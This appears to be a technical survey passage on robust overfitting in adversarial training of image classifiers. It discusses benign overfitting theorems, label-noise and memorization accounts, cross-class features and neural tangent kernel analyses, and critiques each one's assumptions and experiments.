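In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data perfectly, sometimes including wrong labels, and still does well on new data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proved that this can happen in adversarial training. The data come from two noisy clusters, one per class. Under moderate attacks, the trained linear classifier fits the noisy training set and comes close to the lowest possible clean and robust error. In 2024, Wang and colleagues extended the result to two-layer networks.

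A simple classifier shows what separates these cases from the harmful ones. It is the averaging rule from the model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which x = yμ + σg and w is the average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖₂/(σ√d). The squared length of w is then about

‖μ‖₂² (1 + 1/(n·SNR²))

The second term comes from the training noise left in w. On a new input, the average margin is ‖μ‖₂², and an ℓ2 attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. The classifier can therefore withstand attacks up to about ‖μ‖₂/√(1 + 1/(n·SNR²)). If n·SNR² is large, this is close to ‖μ‖₂, the most any classifier could withstand. If n·SNR² is small, most of w is memorized noise.

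In an example with d = 1,000,000 and SNR² = 0.001, the attack is half as long as μ. With 100 training examples, n·SNR² is 0.1. The classifier fits all of them and makes almost no errors on clean data, because the margin is more than nine standard deviations above zero. However, it withstands attacks only up to about 0.3‖μ‖₂, so this attack succeeds almost every time. With 10,000 examples, n·SNR² is 10. The classifier still fits the training data, but the same attack almost always fails.

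The same quantity appears in Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In their simplified two-layer version, one of M patches contains the class signal, a vector of length ‖μ‖₂, and the others contain only noise. The attacker can move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. There are three regimes, in which d_h is the width of the attention layer:

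| Size of ε | Effect on training | Condition for benign overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order ‖μ‖₂/log d_h | Attention learns to find the signal, almost as in ordinary training | n·SNR² at least of constant order |
| Above that, up to order ‖μ‖₂ | Attention stays nearly uniform, and the network acts as a linear model that trains M times more slowly | n·SNR² at least of order 1/(target training loss) |
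| ‖μ‖₂ or more | The attacker can make the two classes look identical | None: every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

In the first two regimes, robust error on new data is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)²), where C is a constant. In experiments on synthetic data with 2 to 22 training examples, the boundary between low and high test accuracy followed a curve of constant n·SNR², as the theory predicts.

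These theorems show that reaching near-zero robust training loss does not by itself cause robust overfitting. But their conditions are far from those of normal image training. The Vision Transformer theorem requires the number of values in each patch to be larger than n² times the width of the attention layer, where n is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, while a whole image has 3,072 values. The bound also applies at a chosen stopping time, so robust error could have been lower earlier or could rise later.

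### Exact training dynamics

Tracking the error during training requires equations for the weights at every step. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives them for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models under ℓ2 attacks. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian clusters, and each step of gradient descent uses one new example. As the number of inputs grows, the randomness averages out and the robust error follows a curve given by a system of differential equations.

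For linear regression on a single cluster, the average weight update is the same as in ordinary training with a changing learning rate and a changing ridge penalty. If e is the root-mean-square clean error and q = ‖w‖₂/e, the penalty is

(ε² + cε/q) / (1 + cεq), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.80 early in training, when ‖w‖₂ might be 0.1 and e might be 1. Later, when ‖w‖₂ is 1 and e is 0.1, it is only 0.01. Adversarial training therefore regularizes this model strongly at first and much less once the fit is good. If training reused its examples, the weaker penalty might allow overfitting.

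Sabelli's model cannot reproduce the rise and fall of robust overfitting, because training in it never uses an example twice. There is therefore no fixed training set to memorize and no gap between training and test error. Training can still move away from the best weights, though. In ordinary linear regression without label noise, every example's gradient is zero at the best weights, but this is not true under attack. A step of fixed size can therefore overshoot, and no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress toward the best weights.

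Other researchers have derived similar equations for ordinary training that passes over the same data repeatedly. Extending them to adversarial training would give an exact model in which robust overfitting could occur.

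## 2021–2025: label noise, memorization and a shifting training distribution

Unlike image networks, the solvable models cannot learn features, so several groups studied those networks directly between 2021 and 2025. They first ran experiments to find out what changes while robust accuracy declines, then added some mathematics.

### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that this makes some labels wrong.

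Suppose everyone calls a certain photograph a cat, but after an attack 90% do and the other 10% split evenly among the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. If we drew labels for 1,000 such images from these probabilities, about 100 would not be "cat". Adversarial training labels all 1,000 as cats, so Dong, Liu and Shang count about 10% of the labels as noise. Even a slight shift in the label probabilities matters because it affects every training image.

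They also proved a lower limit on the noise. Let q be the average probability that a clean image really belongs to its labeled class. Let L be the steepest rate at which this probability changes with the input, and let s and S be the smallest and largest amounts by which it curves. For an attack that takes one gradient step against the true probabilities,

share of noisy labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(s/L) − (ε²/4)S − (a sampling term of order 1/√n)

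When the perturbation budget ε is small, the limit grows with ε, and it is higher when the clean images are ambiguous. Both trends match the experiments, in which robust overfitting weakened at small budgets and on images that a group of networks classified with high confidence.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, though. If every clean label is certain, as in the cat example, q = 1 and the limit is below zero. The probability must also curve in every direction, although many changes to an image's pixels barely affect what it shows. To cover attacks on a trained network, Dong, Liu and Shang proved that the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The error limit in that result depends on how many small balls are needed to cover the training images. If no two images share a ball, the limit for ten classes is above 1.8, although the distance it bounds can never exceed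 1. Larger balls reduce the term that depends on their number but increase another.

The experiments are stronger. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to attack 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on the fixed, perturbed images. This produced clear overfitting at ε = 16/255, while the original images produced none. Gaussian noise also produced none, even at 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that changes during training, but changing the images is not enough to cause it.

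They also trained for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. Robust test error fell steadily in a small network, and fell and then rose in a medium-sized one. In a larger network, it fell, rose and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training shows this last pattern mainly when many labels are wrong.

Label noise could also explain why overfitting does little harm to clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes networks that fit training data containing deliberately wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack rose sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly.

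As a remedy, Dong, Liu and Shang replaced each label with a mixture of the original label and the probabilities predicted by a previously trained robust network. With the original labels, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from a best of 47.35% to 41.42% at the end of training. With the mixed labels, it fell from 49.05% to 48.80%.

The main difficulty is that this noise differs from ordinary wrong labels. In the example, "cat" is still the best guess for all 1,000 images, so a network that fits the labels becomes too confident but makes no mistakes. The noise does real harm only when the attack makes an image more likely to belong to another class. None of this work measured how often that happens at 8/255, where people usually see no change.

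### Memorizing hard examples

In the same year, Dong, Xu and colleagues tested whether a network can memorize adversarial examples. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which leave no pattern to learn, and trained networks on them adversarially. PGD training failed to fit the labels, but TRADES reached almost 100% training accuracy both with and without attacks.

The network was therefore large enough to fit the random labels, and the difference came from the training method. TRADES fitted the clean images first, and robust accuracy began to rise only after about 25 epochs. PGD training has no such easy first stage, and its gradients are less stable. Dong, Xu and colleagues attributed this to the same jumps that appear in the stability bound of Xiao and colleagues. When PGD training began with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked images,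 it could fit the random labels too.

These networks are also useful for testing theories of generalization. A network that has memorized random labels has learned nothing that applies to new images, so a good measure of complexity should be higher for it than for a network trained on true labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried four measures, and three of them, including one that appears in bounds on the robust generalization gap, sometimes gave the opposite order. The most reliable measure was how flat the loss stays as the weights change.

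One proposed explanation for robust overfitting is that some images lie so close to a class boundary that no network should be certain of their class under attack, but training with the usual labels still pushes the network toward certainty. On this account, the network fits the easy images early in training and later memorizes the hard ones, which makes it less robust on new data. Theorists have since proved versions of this idea for simplified networks.

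Dong, Xu and colleagues tested whether an image's difficulty depends on the image itself or on the particular network. They trained two networks separately and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The rank correlation was 0.85, so for about 92% of pairs of images, the same image had the higher loss in both networks. They also penalized departures from a running average of the network's earlier predictions, which discourages sudden increases in confidence. This cut the fall in accuracy under ten-step PGD from 7.7 points to about 1.

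Some images are clearly harder than others, but that does not show that fitting them causes the decline in robust test accuracy. Training without them tests this directly.

### Leaving examples out

In 2022, Yu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and removed images according to their current loss under attack. Robust overfitting still occurred when they removed high-loss images just before robust test accuracy normally starts to fall, but it disappeared when they ignored low-loss images from the start of training.

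This seems to contradict the memorization account, and Tian (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, lists the conflict as a sign that nobody yet understands robust overfitting. Part of the conflict comes from timing. Yu and colleagues divided the small-loss images into those whose losses were already small before the learning rate fell and those whose losses became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline. When an image's loss goes from large to small, the network has just managed to fit it, so the same image can be "hard" at one time and "small-loss" at another.

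Some of the conflict remains. If the hardest images were essential to the decline, removing them should have weakened it considerably. Images of medium difficulty may cause most of the decline, or the hardest remaining images may have the same effect as those removed.

Yu and colleagues instead proposed that as the network becomes more robust, a fixed attack becomes too weak to challenge it on some images, and that training on these images does harm. They offered no theorem, and their experiment has a simpler explanation. Ignoring an image whenever its loss is small amounts to early stopping for that image, which keeps the network from fitting the training set closely and would reduce overfitting whatever its cause.

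### A game that loses its balance

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied what lets the network suddenly fit these images by treating adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who changes the images, and a trainer, who changes the weights. At a high learning rate, the two reach a balance and robust accuracy levels off. Cutting the learning rate lets the trainer make finer adjustments and memorize attacked images that it could not fit before.

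In their experiments, robust accuracy on new images started to fall as soon as they cut the learning rate, no matter when they cut it, and larger cuts caused larger falls. Accuracy did not fall if they left the rate unchanged. They also saved attacked images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The network classified most of these images correctly after a cut, but fewer than 25% from epoch 150 onward without one.

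They explain the harm with non-robust features, a term from Ilyas and colleagues (2019) for patterns that help classify clean images but that a small attack can reverse. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training image of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the cut, the network memorizes the correct label, "dog", and so links the cat pattern to dogs. Adding more of that pattern to a new image of a cat can then make the network classify it as a dog, so the attacker no longer needs a pattern from another class.

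Wang and colleagues formalized this with a set H of the features that the trainer can make robust on the training data at a given learning rate. A non-robust feature is "falsely memorized" if it is outside H before the learning-rate cut and inside it afterwards. No theorem shows that such features exist or how much they reduce accuracy.

However, the account makes the unusual prediction that if a model often mistook dogs for cats in training before the cut, it should more often mistake new cats for dogs after it. Wang and colleagues found that this reversed correlation between classes rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. Neither label noise nor memorization alone predicts the reversal, so the finding is some of the most specific evidence for any account of robust overfitting.

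They also found that larger budgets made robust overfitting worse only up to about 10/255, beyond which the decline shrank. In their account, a weak attack adds few non-robust features to memorize, while a very strong one adds features that even the strengthened trainer cannot fit. Raising the attack budget after the cut did reduce the overfitting. A method that instead combined a smaller cut with a penalty for departing from a running average of the network reached 51.13% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best and 51.22% at the end.

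The chief objection is that robust overfitting can occur without an abrupt cut in the learning rate, as Rice and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues had found. Dong, Liu and Shang saw it even at a fixed rate of 0.1, although they trained for longer and without the usual weight decay. Wang and colleagues reply that gradual schedules only delay the point at which the trainer becomes too strong. That may be true, but they have no measure of balance that is independent of how well the network fits its attacked images. Without one, almost any case of robust overfitting could count as a loss of balance.

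### Training images that become harder to learn from

The attacks also change during training because each one targets the current weights, so the network in effect trains on a slightly different set of images at every step. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) tested whether these sets become harder to learn from.

They saved a network at several points during PGD training. For each saved version, they perturbed every training and test image once with an attack on that version. They then trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, without further attacks, and measured its error on the perturbed test images.

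| Dataset | Saved versions compared | Earlier test error | Later test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 and 120 | 3.6% | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 and 120 | 19% | 48.99% |
| Ten-class subset of ImageNet | 20 and 60 | 21.65% | 38.52% |

The original network's robust generalization gap widened at about the same time. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the new networks' error stayed low throughout. Changing the weight penalty raised or lowered the gap and the error together.

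This is surprising because the new network starts from random weights and shares nothing with the old one except the attacked images, which stay within ε of the originals however late the attack. But the attack uses the correct label, even on test images, so it may leave traces that reveal the class. An error of 3.6% is about what a network achieves on clean CIFAR-10 images. Some of the later rise could come from attacks that no longer leave these traces, though an error of 24% suggests they also remove or obscure useful information.

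To explain the rise, Tian and Mao introduced local dispersion. Take an image x with label y, add two independent random changes ρ and ρ′ from within the budget, and run the attack from each starting point. If Q is the attack, the dispersion is

γ(x, y) = E‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖₂²

A linear classifier has no dispersion if the attack takes enough steps, because every starting point leads to the same corner of the box. When the loss surface is irregular, nearby starting points can lead to very different attacked images, so a test image may end up far from a training image it resembled before the attack.

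Their theorem considers a loss function f that is at most B and changes by at most K per unit of distance in the input. It also assumes that each real image comes from a perfectly robust one through the addition of uniform noise of size up to ε. For n attacked images with d values each, the gap between the average of f on the sample and its true average is, with probability at least 1 − ω, at most

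(2K/√n)·√(E γ) + 2K√d·ε/√n + (2B/√n)·(√(log(1/ω)/2) + 1)

Only the first term contains the dispersion. In experiments, dispersion and the new networks' error both rose during training. The attacked images moved closer to the originals on average, but the directions of the perturbations became more varied.

The theorem adds less than it seems to because it applies to a function chosen before anyone sees the data. For such a function, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a bound smaller than the third term alone, so the first two terms are unnecessary. In training, the function is chosen using the data, so the bound must hold for many functions at once. Tian's thesis presents such a bound, again with dispersion as the key quantity. But it bounds the error of a newly trained network on frozen images, and this error is linked to robust overfitting in the original network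 only by a correlation.

Dong, Liu and Shang used frozen images in almost the same experiment as Tian and Mao. They attributed the overfitting to wrong labels, while Tian and Mao attribute the difficulty to scattered attacks. Neither experiment separates these explanations, because an attack that scatters images more widely could also make the labels match the images less well.

### Features shared between classes

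In 2025, Wei and colleagues proposed that adversarial training first learns cross-class features, which are shared by more than one class, as wheels are by cars and trucks, and later stops using them. The usual labels assign all the probability to one class, but wheels always provide some evidence for the other. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels, but it then has less evidence to tell a car from a cat.

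To measure this, they calculated how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images, and averaged the results for each class. They then computed the cosine similarity between classes and summed the positive values. With ten classes, the total is at most 90.

| Training budget | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
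|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At 2/255, the score hardly changed between the best and last versions. Above 8/255, the networks learned fewer shared features and so had fewer to lose, which fits the smaller decline Wang and colleagues had found. In one-step training, the score fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

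Wei and colleagues concluded that forgetting shared features underlies both failures. This is doubtful for catastrophic overfitting. They measured the score on attacked images, and after a collapse the attack drastically changes the network's internal responses, so a low score could just reflect the attack's success. Their account also doesn't explain why the collapse is sudden or why it depends on the number of attack steps.

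Their theorems use a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training chooses a weight w₁ for the exclusive features and w₂ for the shared ones, neither of them negative, to minimize an attacked loss plus the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Working through the loss gives the solution

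w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = max(0, (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)/λ)

The extra σ/√π appears because the loss depends only on the strongest rival class, the one whose comparison happens to have the weaker shared feature. Training therefore drops the shared features once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2.

With μ = σ = 1, this happens at ε ≈ 0.22. At ε = 0.3, training uses only the exclusive features, and the correct class has about a 66% chance of scoring higher than a given rival class under attack. Giving both kinds of feature equal weight would raise that chance to 71%. The classifier that minimizes the loss is therefore not the most robust one, which supports the general idea.

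But the model does not reproduce the training curve. If gradient descent starts from zero, both weights move steadily toward their final values, so the model never learns shared features and then forgets them. It also has no finite training set, so robust accuracy cannot rise on the training data while it falls on new data.

### Whether the accounts can all be true

None of these formal results includes training time. The comparison therefore rests on experiments and informal arguments.

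| Account | Worse overfitting up to about 10/255 | Less overfitting above that | Overfitting at a fixed learning rate | Little loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise and memorization | Labels fit worse as ε grows | Unexplained | Expected, given enough time | Wrong labels harm robustness more |
| Game imbalance | More false patterns to memorize | Attacks become too strong to memorize | Unclear without a measure of balance | False patterns matter mainly under attack |
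| Shifting distribution | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Cross-class features | More shared features lost | Fewer shared features learned | Not addressed | Ordinary networks use few shared features |

Most of the accounts are compatible because they could describe different parts of one process. Some attacked images are hard to fit with full confidence. A lower learning rate or more training lets the network fit them anyway, by linking misleading patterns to the wrong classes and relying less on features that classes share. Its decision boundary becomes more irregular, which scatters later attacks. Each step has some experimental support, but nobody has shown that each one causes the next.

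The remedies do not help to choose between the accounts. Softer labels reduce robust overfitting, and every account except the shifting distribution readily explains why. Softer labels could correct the noise, discourage memorization, prevent false links between patterns and classes, or preserve shared features.

The accounts differ on what is necessary for robust overfitting. It occurs even at a fixed learning rate, so a cut in the rate is not essential. The damage also shrinks at very large perturbation budgets, which wrong labels alone cannot explain unless the network can no longer fit them. A theory that combined label noise with a limit on what the network can memorize would resolve both problems, but it would have to calculate that limit and how it changes during training.

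## 2023: wide networks and the fading effect of adversarial training

In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, Fu and Wang (2023) used the neural tangent kernel to derive a formula for a deep network's output at every moment of adversarial training, assuming infinitely wide layers. They concluded that the effect of the attacks gradually fades, leaving the network that ordinary training would have produced.

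### The neural tangent kernel

Training a network on one image also changes its output on others. Take a network with a single output f(x), and train it on an image x′ with label y′ and squared loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². A gradient step of size τ changes the weights by −τ(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists how fast the output on x′ changes with each weight. For a small step, the output on another image x then changes by about

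−τ K(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It is large when the same weights affect the outputs on x and x′ in the same way, so correcting the error on x′ also moves the output on x.

In most networks, K changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers, because so many weights contribute to the output that each one barely moves. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, changing each unit's weights by order 1/√m is enough to change the output substantially. For a given image, only about √m of the m units then switch on or off. Researchers call this lazy training. On the standard view, the hidden units of such a network respond to the same patterns after training as before, so the network does not learn features. St-Arnaud (2025)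 disputes this view in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

A fixed kernel makes the training equations solvable. Let r be the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training images, and let K also stand for the table of kernel values between those images. When the training steps are very small, dr/dt = −Kr, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). The output on a new image x is a weighted sum of its similarities K(x, xᵢ) to the training images.

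Suppose two training images each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, and the network's output starts at zero. If both labels are 1, both errors shrink as exp(−1.9t), and the final weights in the sum are 0.53 and 0.53. If the labels are 1 and −1, the errors shrink only as exp(−0.1t), and the final weights are 10 and −10. The network therefore takes 19 times as long to fit different labels on two similar images as to fit the same label, and it needs much larger weights, which make its output steep between the images. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that for fully connected ReLU networks, the slowest learning speed is roughly proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs.

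### Earlier results for wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used the near-linearity of wide networks to show that adversarial training reduces the training loss. They kept the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. If the network is wide enough, the loss under the training attack comes within any chosen tolerance of the lowest worst-case loss achievable in that region. The theorem covers any attack, even one whose perturbations change abruptly as the weights change. But the required width is enormous, and it grows by a factor of up to 128 when the tolerance is halved and up to 65,536 when the depth is doubled.

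The theorem concerns only training images, so it cannot explain robust overfitting. It also bounds only the loss under the attack used in training. If that attack is FGSM, a low loss does not guarantee that the network resists PGD, so the theorem does not rule out catastrophic overfitting. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) gave guarantees for clean and robust accuracy on new data, but such guarantees are upper bounds on the error.

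Gao and colleagues also showed that fitting data robustly takes more capacity than fitting it without attacks. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A class needs a VC dimension of at least order nd to robustly fit any n examples with d input values each. Without attacks, some networks can fit n examples with a VC dimension of order n log n.

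A lazily trained network may not be able to be robust at all. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay within order 1/√m of their starting values. For inputs of length 1, the output is of order 1 and its gradient with respect to the input has length about √d, so a single gradient step of length about 1/√d is enough to change the predicted class. With high probability, every network in this region has a robust error of at least 90% under attacks of this size, even after adversarial training.

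The networks in Fu and Wang's theory would have no robustness to lose if this applied to them. Fu and Wang object that real inputs do not have length 1. The condition on the width is a more serious limit. For inputs with d values, the width must be at least d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the lower limit is about 230 million and the upper limit, ignoring an unknown constant, is about 960. The theorem therefore probably covers no network for images of this size.

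Experiments by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues still suggest that robustness requires leaving the lazy regime. They used PGD to train networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s while keeping the weights close to their starting values. At full image size and an attack length of 0.2, robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero when they limited each unit's movement to less than about 25/√m. With a slightly looser limit, the networks could become completely robust.

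### An attack that multiplies the error

A fixed perturbation budget is hard to include in these equations because the attack stops abruptly at the edge of the box. Fu and Wang removed the box and used an attack that starts at the training image and follows the gradient of the loss uphill for a fixed search time S. Its strength depends on a learning rate hᵢ(t), which may differ between images and change during training.

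For a network with one output and squared loss, let gᵢ be the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the input at image i. During the attack, the error grows at the rate hᵢgᵢ times its current size. Fu and Wang keep gᵢ at its value before training, so the attack multiplies the error on image i by

aᵢ(t) = exp(gᵢ hᵢ(t) S)

Each training step then uses this larger error. In the simplified, linearized network, the step is otherwise the same as in ordinary training, and the kernel compares clean images with one another. The equation for the errors on clean training images becomes

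dr/dt = −K A(t) r

where A(t) is a diagonal table of the factors aᵢ(t).

Fu and Wang proved that over any fixed length of training, the outputs of a fully connected network approach those of its linearized version as the network's layers widen. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the loss gradients, added up over training and over each attack, stay bounded.

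They then solved the equation for squared loss. Averaged over random starting weights, the output of an infinitely wide network is

f_t(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) y

Here K(x, X) lists the new image's similarities to the training images, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix. Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the integral of aᵢ from 0 to t. In ordinary training every aᵢ is 1, so every diagonal entry of Ξ(t) is t. The attack enters the formula only through Ξ(t), where it makes a training image's entry grow faster, as if that image had its own clock and the attack sped it up.

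This formula needs a condition that Fu and Wang do not state. Their proof divides training into short intervals and combines a product of matrix exponentials into a single exponential, which is valid in general only if the matrices commute. For images with nonzero kernel values between them, the matrices commute only if the factors aᵢ stay in the same proportion to one another throughout training. The formula is exact if the factors are constant, but not if the attack strengthens on only some images.

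### Why the effect fades

The simplest case has one training image, with a kernel value of 1, a target of 1, a starting output of 0 and an attack factor of e ≈ 2.718. After training for time t, the size of the error is exp(−t) in ordinary training and exp(−2.718t) in adversarial training.

| Training time t | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Adversarial training, error under attack |
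|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.718 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.066 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |

The difference between the two clean errors peaks at 0.35 around t = 0.58 and then shrinks to zero. Although Ξ(t) = 2.718t keeps growing, its effect disappears because e^(−KΞ(t)) approaches zero, so f_t(x) approaches K(x, X)K⁻¹y, the same limit as in ordinary training.

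To prove that the effect fades for many images, Fu and Wang assumed that the perturbations are small, and suggested that large ones might prevent the fading. The result follows from their equation without this assumption. The quantity rᵀK⁻¹r, which is positive unless every error is zero, falls at the rate 2rᵀAr. If the attack never reduces an error, every factor is at least 1, so this rate is at least twice the sum of the squared errors, and the errors go to zero for attacks of any strength. The equations also imply that the outputs on the clean training images determine the output on any new image, so once the network fits every label, the attack used in training no longer affects its outputs.

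The attack may have little effect earlier in training either. In this model, if every image has the same factor, adversarial training takes the network through the same states as ordinary training, but faster. In the one-image case, adversarial training at t = 1 gives the same network as ordinary training at t = 2.718. In the infinite-width limit, gᵢ depends only on the length of the input, so images of equal length attacked at the same rate have equal factors.

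Fu and Wang also do not prove that ordinary training ends with a fragile network, or that the network was more robust earlier. Hou and colleagues proved both for ordinary training of wide networks on regression problems with noisy labels. Stopping training at a suitable time achieves the best possible rate for robust error, whereas the fully trained network has a robust error of at least a constant times log(nr^d), where n is the number of examples, r the attack radius and d the number of inputs. This bound grows without limit if the number of training points within the attack radius does.

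The two results leave a wide gap in training time. With one input variable, 100 examples and a target function as smooth as the kernel's own functions, the recommended stopping time is n^(2/3), or about 22, while the bound on the damage applies only after n⁷, or 10¹⁴. In exact calculations on synthetic data and a medical dataset, error fell and then rose both with and without attacks. In robust overfitting, however, clean accuracy usually does not deteriorate. Attackers who can reach many training points are also implausible for images.

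### The test on CIFAR-10

Fu and Wang turned their formula into Adv-NTK, a training method for infinitely wide networks. It adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ directly instead of calculating them from an attack. Of 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, they used 10,000 to build the kernel and the other 2,000 to choose the entries that gave the lowest loss under PGD. With ten classes, there were 100,000 entries to adjust.

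They compared it with ordinary adversarial training of finite networks and with the plain kernel solution, which involves no attacks. The table shows robust accuracy on the test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Adversarial training, final | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
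| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.11% | 4.07% | 21.46% |

Adv-NTK was much more robust than the plain kernel, so Ξ can provide useful robustness. The comparison with adversarial training overstates Adv-NTK's advantage. The ten-layer network's 10% accuracy is no better than guessing, so it had evidently failed to train. The table also uses the last checkpoint, and Adv-NTK did not beat the best one. On SVHN, adversarial training of the three-layer convolutional network reached 57.07% at 4/255, compared with 22.83% for Adv-NTK.

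The experiment does not test the explanation of robust overfitting, because the method never runs the training process that supposedly makes the effect of Ξ fade. The chosen entries need not match those an attack would produce. A small entry stops the network from fully fitting an image, so Adv-NTK may work as early stopping applied to each image separately.

The plain-kernel column gives the theory's prediction for very long training. The five-layer network should move toward 4.74% but still had 21.05% after 20,000 training steps. The fading was therefore far from complete in the paper's example. This does not refute the theorem, because the network was only 512 units wide and its training was finite.

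### A first explanation for deep networks?

Fu and Wang claim to give the first theoretical explanation of robust overfitting in deep networks. Xiao and colleagues had already derived bounds that grow with training time, though their main theorem requires a convex loss. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025), first released in 2023, analyzed how two-layer networks memorize noise during training. Fu and Wang's formula appears to be the first for adversarial training of networks of any depth, but it explains robust overfitting only if its simplifications preserve the cause.

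The attack is the most damaging simplification. An attack with a fixed budget adds to the error, while Fu and Wang's attack multiplies it. Under a fixed budget, a linear model that fits every clean label still has a robust loss of (ε‖w‖\*)², so reducing ‖w‖\* still lowers the loss. Under Fu and Wang's attack, once the model fits a clean label, the loss and its gradient are zero at the starting point, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. Strengthening the attack as the error shrinks does not help, because keeping its effect constant would require an infinite factor when the fit is exact.

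The theory also fails to match robust overfitting on the training data, where resistance to PGD should keep improving. It predicts a network that resists the attack used in training but is otherwise ordinary, and ordinary networks are usually vulnerable to PGD even on their training images. This outcome is closer to catastrophic overfitting, although the theory does not predict a sudden collapse.

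The attack's typical change to each pixel also shrinks as the theorem's limit approaches, because the number of inputs, d, goes to infinity along with the layer widths while the perturbation's Euclidean length stays bounded. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, the length of a full-size perturbation instead grows as √d. This difference matters because the linearized network computes its weight updates from clean images, which is reasonable only if the attack barely changes an image's similarity to others.

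### The moving kernel and the limit of infinite time

The kernels of real networks change during training. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and measured its kernel on 500 images after every epoch. The kernel changed rapidly for about ten epochs and then hardly at all until epoch 100, when the learning rate fell. It then began to change sharply again and kept changing sharply until training ended. Robust overfitting also usually begins at epoch 100 in this schedule, so the fixed-kernel approximation fails during the period the theory needs to explain.

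Robustness may also be a property of the kernel itself. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Loo and colleagues that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from ordinary training, and that this kernel inherits the network's robustness. In Fu and Wang's theory, both kinds of training have the same kernel, so the theory cannot describe this robustness or its loss.

Li and colleagues also replaced adversarial training with ordinary training for the first part of a run. They reported no loss of performance when the network trained on clean images for as many as 140 of the 200 epochs, which roughly halved the computation. By then, an ordinary network normally fits nearly all its training images. In Fu and Wang's equation, the attack multiplies the training error, so with almost no error left, adversarial training could hardly change the network. In Li and colleagues' experiments,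 it still made the network robust. The comparison is imperfect because the theory uses squared loss, which can reach zero, while classifiers usually train with a loss that only approaches zero.

Squared loss is probably not the main problem, however. Fu and Wang used it to train their finite networks on CIFAR-10 and still saw robust accuracy rise and then slowly fall in most cases. The choice of loss does limit the mathematics, because the formula and the proof of fading do not extend to the other smooth losses that the approximation theorem covers.

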